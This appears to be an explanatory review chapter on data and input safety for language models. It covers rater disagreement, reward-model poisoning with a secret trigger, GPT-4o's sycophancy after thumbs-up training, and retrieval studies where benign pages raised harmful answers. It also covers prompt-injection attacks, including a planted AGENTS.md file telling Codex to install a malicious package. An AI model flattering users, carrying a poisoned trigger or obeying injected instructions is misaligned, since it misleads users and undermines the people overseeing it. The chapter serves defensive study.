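The shared blind spot also makes the raters look more accurate than they are. If their mistakes were independent, any two raters would agree on 82% of items. With the blind spot, they agree on 90.5%, because they always agree on the items they all get wrong. An employer who assumed independent mistakes would infer from the 90.5% that each rater is right about 95% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. A fourth rater who could see the danger would be outvoted three to one, and the Dawid–Skene model would count that rater's correct labels as errors and give the rater less weight.

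The employer can look for a blind spot by asking someone with different expertise to check a random sample of the items that all the raters agreed on. In this example, 100 such items would include about six that all three raters got wrong. Most quality checks focus on disputed items, where these shared errors don't appear.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Qualified specialists should miss less than general raters, but they may not agree on what a good answer is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote the answers. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including the severity of any potential harm,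 its likelihood, and empathy. They practised using the scales in a 90-minute group session, then worked alone.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. A common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor. Agreement was lowest for boundaries (how clearly an answer explained the model's limits and role), at 0.087, and highest for active listening, at 0.295. The two harm scales scored 0.161 and 0.186. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings was more reliable, but the correlation for boundaries was still only 0.223.

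Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, though it was slightly higher on answers that might reinforce hallucinations. Ratings of those answers differed from the average of the three psychiatrists by 0.602 points, compared with 0.598 for answers that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. The difference was 0.461 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

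The researchers interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that the disagreement was principled. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold answer might make a person close the chat and never seek help. Expert C thought that an answer that suits one cultural community might be wrong for another. If these different priorities explain the ratings, an average of the three represents a view that none of the experts holds.

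The best evidence for this reading comes from the boundaries scale. Expert C gave high scores only to answers that reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. As a result, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4, which is far too regular to be carelessness.

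The gap may come from the scale, which combined two questions, rather than from a clash of principles. A 2 meant an answer that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 meant one that stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when necessary. An answer that recommended professional care and didn't overstep, but had no disclaimer, had no obvious score. Each psychiatrist had to decide which part mattered more, and asking the two questions separately might have removed much of the gap.

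The harm ratings fit the researchers' explanation less well. C gave the highest scores on both harm scales. On the scales the psychiatrists used, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so by that definition C saw less harm in the answers than A or B did. Jafari and colleagues take the scores to mean that C saw more harm, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. If C read the scales backwards, the ratings are mistaken. In either case, they don't support the claim that C applied one strict standard throughout.

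Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so it is unclear whether they would have given the same ratings on a second reading. The low agreement figures may also partly reflect how similar the answers' scores were. Average harm scores ranged from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5, and the intraclass correlation tends to be low when the rated items hardly differ.

Pairwise comparisons would also remove some of the disagreement. A's ratings averaged 4.19 and C's 3.64, but a lenient rater is lenient towards both answers in a pair, so the leniency cancels out. Raters would still have different priorities, so B and C might well choose differently if one answer is warm and the other has a clear disclaimer.

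So the case for principled disagreement is fairly strong on boundaries, even if a better scale would reduce the disagreement, but weak on harm. Jafari and colleagues' practical advice is sound whether or not the disagreement is principled. They suggest that experts state their approach before they start, that developers keep ratings from different approaches separate, and that strong disagreement about an answer should lead to more cautious behaviour or a human review. They also want every study to report how well its raters agreed. According to a review they cite, most major papers on human feedback had not done so.

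### Harm ratings that change with the wording

Raters may also disagree with themselves. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings don't reflect a settled opinion, because people often form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It examines a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

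In a second dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. This matters less than the reactor example, because people are unlikely to have a firm opinion about a chatbot saying "Hi there!"

The estimate rests on only three pairs of prompts, which the researchers themselves judged to be equivalent. In 70.8% of cases, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other, so most ratings were reasonably stable. Still, the inconsistency would be hard to fix by screening raters during hiring. It persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and a statistical model that included raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of it.

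The less consistent half of raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. This gap could partly be a side effect of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts, but they haven't shown that removing these raters produces a better reward model.

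Repeating questions won't reveal every problem. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant "supportive", will consistently rate the wrong thing. If most raters share that interpretation, they will also agree with each other.

### Dishonest raters

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr studied what happens when some raters, unlike those discussed so far, deliberately mislabel data. They took a public set of human choices between more and less harmful answers, added a secret trigger to some of the prompts, and reversed the choices for those prompts. They then trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the altered data.

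Reversing 0.5% of the choices, or 212 conversations, was enough to damage the reward models. On prompts with the trigger, the smaller model scored the safer answer higher 73% of the time before the reversal, but only 42.5% of the time after it. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall even when the researchers reversed 10% of the choices, so the usual tests would have missed the damage.

The final chat model was harder to corrupt. An attacker had to poison about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 conversations, before the model reliably gave harmful answers to prompts with the trigger. One reason is that a dishonest rater has less control over the last stage of training. The model writes its own answers then and the reward model scores them, so the rater can't write a harmful answer or label one directly. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates some false labels because it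 already has to work with honest raters who often disagree.

The 5% threshold depends on the setup. When the dishonest choices all concerned one harmful topic, 3% was enough, though the effect was mostly limited to that topic. Three percent was also enough when the last stage ran through the data twice. In the experiments, nobody checked for dishonest labels and both stages used the same prompts, so different procedures could make an attack harder.

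Souly and colleagues later found that the number of planted examples matters more than their share. If that also held for human feedback, a larger dataset would give less protection than the 5% figure suggests. But it may not hold, because fine-tuning examples show a model exactly what to write, while false feedback affects it only through the reward model. Rando and Tramèr's results hint that the share matters more for human feedback, although they didn't vary the size of the dataset.

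They also warned that the risk could grow if developers trained automatically on feedback from millions of chatbot users. Within two years, OpenAI had trained a model partly on such feedback, and the problem that followed didn't require an attacker.

### Honest ratings that rewarded flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a small change in tone could affect many conversations.

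OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

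An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the signal from users scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

If its weight falls to 60%, the result is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and the flattering answer wins even though no rating has changed and every user has honestly reported what they liked.

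Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those used in the release decision measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. The trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal, because both relied on what users liked at the time. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

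In this case, a few experts were right to have vague doubts, and the satisfaction of a larger number of users was misleading. Experts shouldn't always overrule users, who know best whether an answer was what they wanted. But users who rate an answer seconds after reading it can't take account of its later effects. A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study made the same point about reassurance, which may feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted on Willison's technology blog, 2025).

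The evidence that thumbs-up ratings caused the problem is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said several changes may have contributed, and gave no figures for the effect of each. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and hold back a model over behaviour problems, even when user trials go well.

### Real documents from past jobs

Contractors can also supply accurate, professional material that they have no right to share. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* summarises a January 2026 *Wired* report that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a firm that recruits people to train and evaluate models, were asking contractors for real work from past or current jobs. The companies wanted actual files, such as spreadsheets, presentations and code, along with the original request from a manager or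 colleague. They preferred complex work that had taken hours or days.

Despite that headline, there is stronger evidence that OpenAI planned to use the files to test models than to train them. The internal OpenAI document quoted in the article says the purpose is to measure how well models perform the tasks. *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) also describes the project as a way to test AI on real work.

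OpenAI told contractors to remove personal information, confidential data and unreleased business plans, and offered a ChatGPT-based tool to help. Legal experts warned that this relies heavily on contractors to judge what is confidential, and that neither people nor software will catch everything. Even with names removed, for instance, a competitor may be able to identify both companies in a planned takeover from the figures in a valuation spreadsheet.

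Handshake was still looking for such material in the autumn. In Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*, the journalist Jules Roscoe describes an offer of $1,000 for each complete set of at least 50 documents behind a news story. The company wanted reporting notes, interview transcripts, source documents and successive drafts as well as the published article. It said it licensed such documents to test how well AI handles professional work. Roscoe saw no ethical reason to accept.

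A reporter's notes may be more useful than the finished article because they show how the work was done. They may also include the name of an anonymous source, or an accusation the reporter couldn't confirm and chose not to publish. As with the bird-flu papers, more reliable material could do more harm if it leaked.

Using the files only for testing reduces the risk that a model will later reproduce them from memory, because the model doesn't train on them. But the people who prepare and grade the tests may still read the files, and a developer could decide to train on them later. Before accepting a file, a developer therefore needs to know whether the former employer or client agreed to share it, whether anyone could be identified from what remains, and which uses the agreement covers. A contractor's accuracy record doesn't include this information, which is one reason to store records of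 raters separately from records of hazards.

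## Tool outputs and retrieved pages when nobody is attacking

A released model keeps taking in new text, mostly from searches, links and files. Some of it may contain an attacker's instructions, which the next section covers. But models can also give harmful answers after reading honest pages that nobody has tampered with, even pages that warn against that harm.

### From query to answer

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) divides retrieval into four stages. For each stage, the table shows where a system can check the source and where it can check for hazard.

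| Stage | What happens | Check on the source | Check for hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A user asks for something, and the model decides what to look up | None | The model may refuse the request |
| Retrieval | A search tool picks pages, or the system fetches a link the user supplied | Search ranking or a list of approved sites, if there is one | Only if the developer adds a page filter |
| Adding to the input | The system gives the model the page, an extract or a summary | Perhaps a label with the page's address | Usually none |
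| Answer | The model writes a response | The model may give better sources more weight | The model may refuse, or a filter may block the answer |

Most safeguards restrict queries at the first stage or filter answers at the last. Source checks come mainly in between. A page from a respectable site can therefore look harmless by itself, and the system may never check what the page could do in combination with the user's request.

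### Pages that oppose the harmful act

Nawal and colleagues tested this combination with 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test of whether models refuse. They searched the web for pages on the subject of each request, and GPT-4 graded every page for relevance and stance. The stance scale ran from 1 for a page that opposes the harmful act, perhaps with safety warnings, to 5 for a page that provides what was requested. This produced 1,405 relevant pages.

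Eight open models, with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, then received each request along with a link and an instruction to answer from the page. GPT-4o scored their answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| What the model read | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Relevant page, stance 1 (opposing) | 2.25 |
| Relevant page, stance 2 | 2.73 |
| Relevant page, stance 3 (neutral) | 2.71 |
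| Relevant page, stance 4 | 2.71 |
| Relevant page, stance 5 (enabling) | 2.91 |
| Off-topic page | 1.72 |

Enabling pages had the largest effect, but opposing pages also raised the average, by 25%, which the researchers call the Safe Source Paradox. "Safe" here describes what a page says. Nobody rated the reliability of the sources, so the experiment doesn't show that reputable sources make answers worse.

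In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page to read. After it fetched a fire-safety page on evacuating a building and recording the details of a bomb threat, it wrote a detailed threat and added that sending it would be illegal.

The effect of opposing pages varied a lot between models. The average rose in seven of the eight, but the increase was statistically reliable in only five. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 1.68 to 2.65, while Gemma 3 12B fell from 2.02 to 1.97.

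The off-topic pages covered malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA and a security flaw in Linux, and some were practical guides. Even so, the average stayed close to its level without retrieval (1.72, or 1.80 in a replication). Although a fire-safety page helped to produce a bomb threat, a guide to making a drug did little to help with an unrelated request.

### Smaller effects on closed models

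The researchers also tried opposing pages on six models that they class as closed, all of which are now old. The average rose by only 0.07 points for o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.09 for GPT-4, three models that refused nearly everything in this test. The increase was larger for DeepSeek-V3 (0.22), Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.39) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.61).

Those averages leave out requests for copyrighted text, where an opposing page made four of the six models much less harmful, by 1.75 to 3.38 points. Nawal and colleagues excluded these requests because the opposing pages tended to discuss enforcement instead of the work the user wanted. That is reasonable, but the averages for the open models include copyright requests, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

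The main result has two other limits. An AI judge scored the answers, although it agreed fairly well with people who rescored 400 of them. Each stance level also had to use different pages, which may also have differed in length, vocabulary or authority, so the comparison between opposing and enabling pages is less certain than the one between having a relevant page and having none.

### Where the harmful detail came from

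An opposing page might make answers worse because it contains dangerous details along with its warnings. To test this, Nawal and colleagues sampled 100 requests for each of two Qwen models and examined the cases in which an opposing page had increased harm (26 for one model and 28 for the other). On the same five-point scale, the pages averaged about 2 and the answers more than 4. About 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page.

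A loose paraphrase would also share few three-word sequences with its original, so that figure proves little. A better test compared each answer with text the same model wrote without the page, after the researchers had removed its tendency to refuse. In 21 of the 25 cases where this comparison was possible, the answer's vocabulary was closer to that text than to the page.

They also had GPT-4o rewrite opposing pages, replacing terms from the harmful subject with neutral ones but keeping the warnings. The estimated probability that the smaller Qwen model would begin with a refusal was 83% with no page, 18% with the original page and 65% with the rewritten one. The larger model followed the same pattern (92%, 30% and 81%). The subject of the page seems to have made refusal less likely, and the model then supplied much of the harmful detail from what it had learned in training.

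If so, the harm came from combining the request with the page. Neither a reliability score for the fire-safety site nor a hazard score for its page would have revealed the problem.

This also suggests another use for pretraining filters, because a model that never learned the dangerous details can't add them. With opposing pages, the larger Qwen model averaged 4.15 on requests it could answer harmfully from memory and 2.25 on the others. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous details in the page itself, as the *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed.

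Harmfulness also depended on the order of events. It averaged 2.66 across all stances when models read the harmful request and then fetched a page, 2.47 when the researchers pasted the same page into the request, and 2.44 when models fetched the page in response to a neutral instruction and then received the harmful request. All three arrangements used identical pages, so the pages' ratings would have been identical too. Nawal and colleagues think that fetching a page for a harmful request partly commits a model to answering it. Fetching the page first reduced harmfulness in seven of the eight open models and improved accuracy on harmless trivia questions. But it made DeepSeek-V3 more harmful, and harmfulness in the open models stayed well above the level without a page.

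### What the filter could see

The researchers then tried Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe, at several points in the process. When it screened pages before the model read them, it flagged 18.8% of the opposing pages and 39.4% of the enabling ones. A filter given only the page cannot detect that someone will use evacuation advice to write a threat.

Next, they showed the filter the request and the page together, using only the opposing and enabling pages. It caught 86.1% of these pairs and stopped none of 488 harmless pairs. When they replaced each harmful request with an instruction to summarise the page and list its main points, it caught 35.0% of the pairs.

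That drop is not necessarily a failure, because a summary of a fire-safety page is harmless and a filter that considers how a page will be used should let it through. Nawal and colleagues did not measure how many of the summaries would have been harmful, but their test does show that the verdict depended heavily on the request. The filter caught 97.1% of the harmful requests when it saw no page, so adding the page made it less effective.

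This is a problem for agents because they often split a task into small steps. A filter that checks only the current step may be applied to an instruction to summarise a page and miss the harmful request that came earlier. Filtering the final answer avoids this problem and worked fairly well, cutting the share of harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1% with retrieval and from 24.6% to 3.6% without. But by the researchers' measure, 21% to 25% of the filter's decisions with retrieval were false alarms, compared with 7% to 9% without.

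Shortening the pages gave less protection. In six of the models, summarizing them removed about a third of the increase in harm, and selecting the most relevant passages removed almost none of it. Both methods keep the text on the subject of the request, which is what makes retrieval useful.

### Harmful answers from Wikipedia

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested retrieval from English Wikipedia, a source that most developers would approve. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without the five best-matching Wikipedia paragraphs. Eight models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the paragraphs.

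Llama 3 8B, for example, went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2%. The researchers used two AI judges to find sets of paragraphs that contained a harmful answer to the question. These made up only 5.3% of the total. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the safe ones, so the overall rate was

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%.

An unsafe paragraph was therefore much more dangerous than a safe one, and filtering pages for hazards would have helped. But safe paragraphs were so much more common that they accounted for more than four-fifths of the unsafe answers.

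Other models responded differently to safe paragraphs. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Gemma 7B gave fewer unsafe answers than before, apparently because it was bad at using documents. It also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs it was given.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model added its own knowledge, even though it was instructed to use only the paragraphs, which is consistent with the later experiments on Qwen. In other cases, it repurposed the page's information. It turned a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit, and an explanation of how to counter climate change denial into material for a speech promoting that denial. So a page that is accurate and harmless to an ordinary reader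 does sometimes supply the substance of a harmful answer.

Models that received paragraphs also received different instructions, and being told to answer from documents may itself make refusal less likely. An and colleagues did not test harmful questions with irrelevant paragraphs, but Nawal and colleagues did. Their off-topic pages came with the same instruction to answer from the page, so the instruction alone probably can't explain the increase.

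### How well models weigh sources

The research discussed so far is about whether a page contributes to harm. Other researchers study whether models take into account who wrote it.

Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models could rank sources correctly when asked but often ignored the ranking in practice. In the simplest of their three tasks, a model received irrelevant documents and one unreliable document that answered a factual question. Its instructions were to disregard untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if nothing better was available. GPT-4o and o3 repeated the unreliable answer at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but repeated it in 37% of cases when the source was 4chan and 71% when it was fan fiction.

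The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. In most of these pairings, o3 answered wrongly less than 10% of the time. The models seemed able to tell the sources apart, but had trouble ignoring the unreliable one when it gave the only available answer. In a third task, which was to write a summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a fan-fiction story was not a factual source, then included a grant programme that only the story mentioned. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

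*Whose Facts Win?* measures the influence of a source more precisely. Its experiments gave 13 open models two tables of invented facts that disagreed on one detail, and recorded the probability of choosing table A's version with and without source names:

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources).

The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But repeating a social media user's table reversed the order in all 13 models, even though the second copy added no evidence or new source. The models still preferred the government's version when one table named two social media users as its sources, so they were responding to repeated text more than to the number of people who agreed. Telling models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original order. Further training of one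 small model reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

Small models can also give weight to a source that deserves none. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave three models with 2 billion to 4 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, each with a hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog favoured a particular answer. If *p* is the probability of choosing an answer, its log-odds are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The effect of a hint was close to

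log-odds with hint = log-odds without hint + *α* + *η*,

where *α* depends on the source and *η* on the question and the suggested answer. The professor had the most influence, but the dog had about as much as the friend. In Qwen and Gemma, the dog's hint added at least 2 on average, enough to raise an answer's probability from 25% to about 71%.

Guo and colleagues also stated how accurate the source was. If a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, the correct adjustment is

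log(3*r* / (1 − *r*)).

The correct adjustment to the suggested answer's log-odds is zero when the source is right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and negative below that. The adjustment should increase by 5.89 as the source's stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%. It increased by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, and both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the source was described as never right. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still added about 0.44, which would raise a 25% chance to 34%. When the researchers placed hints inside an imitation of a retrieved page, explicit warnings not to trust it weakened the effect but did not remove it. The study was limited to small models because it required sampling hundreds of answers per question, so larger models may respond differently.

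All three studies measure belief, using questions about budgets, invented people and exam answers. Better judgement of sources would have helped with the glue on pizza, where the harm came from believing a joke, but not with the bomb threat, because the advice on the fire-safety page was sound and worth believing.

### Harmful text inside an innocent task

In the bomb-threat case, the request was harmful but the page was not. Users also make ordinary requests, such as for a translation, but supply harmful text.

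Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine harmless tasks and gave them to nine models. Translation led to the most harmful output, 51.2% on average, followed by summarising at 40.0%. Writing new posts on the text's topic, which relied more on the model's own knowledge, led to 7.1%. Across all tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 35.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 38.9%, while the much older GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B averaged 21.7% and 4.3%, so newer models did not always produce less harmful output.

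The harm in these translations came almost entirely from the supplied text. The harmful translations averaged 4.94 on a 1-to-5 scale of how closely an answer follows its source. A system that checks only the instruction would find nothing wrong with "translate this".

The researchers compare the models with professional translators, whose code of ethics, the researchers say, requires them to refuse material that could harm the public. But a content moderator may need to read a threat in another language, and a court may need an exact translation of extremist propaganda. The researchers count these translations as failures too, because their tests don't vary who is asking or why. The figures are best read as the rate at which models reproduce harmful text when nobody has given a reason for the translation.

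These results also depend heavily on OpenAI's moderation system, which selected the harmful texts from those an uncensored model wrote and then judged the models' output. It agreed with human reviewers only about 80% of the time. In a smaller test with hateful texts, telling a model to check the text for safety before starting substantially reduced harmful output. Separate filters were easier to get around, because mixing the harmful passage with longer harmless ones lowered the detection rates of four filters by at least 25 percentage points.

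### Misreporting a source because its claims are harmful

A model can also make the opposite mistake and change what a source said because the content seems harmful or false. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of short documents. The two documents in each pair used the same template, but one made a claim that models generally accept and the other contradicted it. The models had to summarise each document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The main measure was

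faithfulness gap = share of faithful summaries of accepted claims − share of faithful summaries of contradicting claims.

The gap was positive in every model, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on safety topics it usually failed by refusing, which readers can see. It refused for 46.6% of the contradicting claims on those topics. Tülu 3 70B, an open model, failed in a worse way because it reversed the document's claim without saying so. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it did this in 46.9% of its summaries of contradicting claims on safety topics, up from 6.2% before that training. The researchers suspect that the training pairs treat accurate summaries of harmful claims as bad answers.

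Some of the contradicting claims were merely false, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems, so the overall gap doesn't measure reactions to hazard alone. The results for safety topics are more relevant here, and they matter for retrieval because many systems summarise a page before passing it on. If a page says a vaccine is dangerous and the summary says it is safe, the summary is more accurate about the vaccine but misrepresents the page. A fact-checker who relied on the summary would conclude that the site had published nothing false.

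The last two studies set partly conflicting standards. Chu and colleagues treat a refusal to process harmful text as the right response, while Zahraei and colleagues count a refusal to summarise as a failure. Refusing makes sense when a member of the public asks a model to process weapon instructions, because any faithful version is dangerous. For a false health claim, a faithful summary with a separate warning is better than a refusal, because the reader learns what the source said and why it is wrong. Gemma 3 27B took this approach in 24.4% of its summaries of contradicting claims on safety topics.

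## Agent inputs that carry instructions

An agent often has to act on instructions that someone other than its user wrote. If a user asks it to deal with their email, one sender may have requested a signed form by Friday, and the user probably wants the agent to prepare the form. People leave comments in shared documents about what to change. A code repository, the folder that holds a software project, often includes a README or AGENTS.md file with directions for working on the code. Web pages include instructions about which button to press.

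In many conventional programs, the programmer decides which inputs are commands and which are data. A language model receives both as one sequence of text. Developers can mark which parts came from the user and which from a tool, but the model has to learn to treat them differently, and it sometimes fails to.

The channel also reveals less about the writer than people tend to assume, because a channel that works correctly can still deliver a stranger's words. A company's mail system can confirm that a message came from a colleague's account, but the colleague may have forwarded a stranger's email without reading to the end. A shared drive holds files that employees saved from the web.

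### How prompt injection has changed

Prompt injection works by placing instructions for an AI agent in content the agent will read. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that an early attacker might have added commands for AI agents to a Wikipedia article, and that models often obeyed because their training hadn't prepared them for hostile text. As models got better at ignoring blunt commands, attackers turned to social engineering, the kind of deception that con artists use on people.

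In 2025, outside researchers told OpenAI about an attack on ChatGPT disguised as a routine office email. It claimed that the assistant already had permission to do what the email asked. The attack worked half the time in testing, but the tests used only one user request, which told the agent to read the day's emails and check every source. The success rate might be higher or lower with other requests.

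Some companies put a filter between the agent and the outside world to separate attacks from ordinary text. According to OpenAI, such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. For example, a thief and a payroll department might use identical wording to request an employee's address.

### What the developers' rules settle

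Anthropic's rules for Claude, by Askell and colleagues, define principals as the parties whose instructions the model should give weight to. The three principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Tool results, documents and search results are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take their presence into account when it decides how to carry out the user's wishes. For example, if a user asks Claude to handle their mail and an email requests a form by Friday, Claude can prepare the form because the user asked it to handle the mail. It treats the sender's request only as information about what is needed.

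A party's role matters more than its identity in determining whether Claude treats its messages as instructions. When one copy of Claude directs several others, it has authority over them, but it treats the reports they send back as information rather than instructions.

Anthropic mostly leaves Claude to judge how reliable a source is. Claude should trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should be sceptical of low-quality websites. The possible harm also affects how much evidence Claude needs about a source. If unverified text in a user's message claims to come from the business that runs the product, Claude should be wary of trusting it more than it trusts the user. Claude can be less wary if the text asks it to be more cautious, because it would follow that request from the user anyway.

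OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its own models, gives tool outputs, file attachments, images and quoted text no authority by default. A user can grant them some, either openly ("follow the steps on this page") or by implication. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's AGENTS and README files. For instructions in tool outputs, OpenAI wants the model to:

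- ignore those clearly unrelated to the task
- follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk
- ask the user about those that might be intended but could have serious side effects
- otherwise make a best guess and state the assumption prominently.

This is the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither entry lists a change to this rule, but both mention small, unspecified edits.

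An input can also have partial authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant to use a customer's written preferences for style only. The customer's note asks the assistant to end each reply with a thank-you and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The assistant should say thank you but refuse free shipping.

| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
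| Reliability | The model judges, with a few examples to guide it | The model judges from the tool, the file's location and how much the user probably knows about the contents |
| Authority | Instructions in outside text are information | Outside text has no authority by default, but the model judges whether the user has implicitly granted some |
| Hazard | A few absolute limits, and judgement for the rest | Some absolute limits, and judgement about side effects for the rest |

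Apart from the absolute limits, both companies let the model judge how hazardous a text is, but they give it a general starting rule for deciding whose instructions have authority. This makes sense because software can record who sent each message separately from the text itself, while hazard depends on what the text contains and how someone will use it. But the rule gives no protection once the user has granted authority to the wrong text.

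In another of OpenAI's examples, an employee tells the assistant to follow the new security procedures on the company's internal wiki. Alongside the ordinary policy, an attacker has added instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. Although the wiki is normally reliable and the employee expressly told the assistant to follow it, OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask, because the steps would weaken security. To do so, the assistant has to recognize from the content that the steps are dangerous.

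Both documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always live up to it.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

OpenAI advises that an AGENTS.md file in the folder where the agent is working is probably more trustworthy than a miscellaneous text file in a downloads folder, and that a random web page deserves no trust. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security described an attack that made these categories harder to tell apart.

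*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, describes an AGENTS.md file, disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines, that appeared in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file contained instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change its own settings and install a malicious software package. Forever's product blocked the package. Codex follows such files only in trusted folders, but it treats the Downloads folder as trusted once the user has worked there. The researchers didn't know how the file had arrived, but noted that a website can put a file in that folder without the user clicking anything. Text from a website can therefore reach the agent as a project file.

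When the researchers reproduced the attack in an isolated environment, Codex ran the program that the file specified in more than 90% of attempts. They also wrote a similar file for Anthropic's Claude Code, which changed its settings as instructed in about half of the tests. These figures don't show which agent is safer, because the tests used different files and counted different actions as success.

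Forever argues that neither company has anything to patch, since agents are supposed to trust the folder they work in and browsers have long been able to save downloads. That seems too pessimistic, because a system that recorded where the file came from could treat it as web text wherever it ended up.

Reading the files in advance may not be enough either. In a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team, a repository that looked clean exposed Claude Code to prompt injection (eWeek, *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, 2026).

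### How OpenAI checks links

An agent can leak private data just by opening a web page, because it sends the full address to the site and an address can contain extra text. The Model Spec gives the example of a user who mentions their income and Social Security number while asking about a tax credit. The agent finds a page that recommends an instant eligibility check, using a link with both numbers in the address. If the agent opens the link, whoever runs the site can read the numbers in its logs. Agents also load addresses in the background, for instance to display an image, so the user may not notice the leak.

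OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why it isn't enough to let agents open only links to well-known sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a link can begin at a trusted site, pass a check that looks only at that first site, and then take the agent to a site that an attacker controls. This can happen even if everything the trusted site publishes is reliable.

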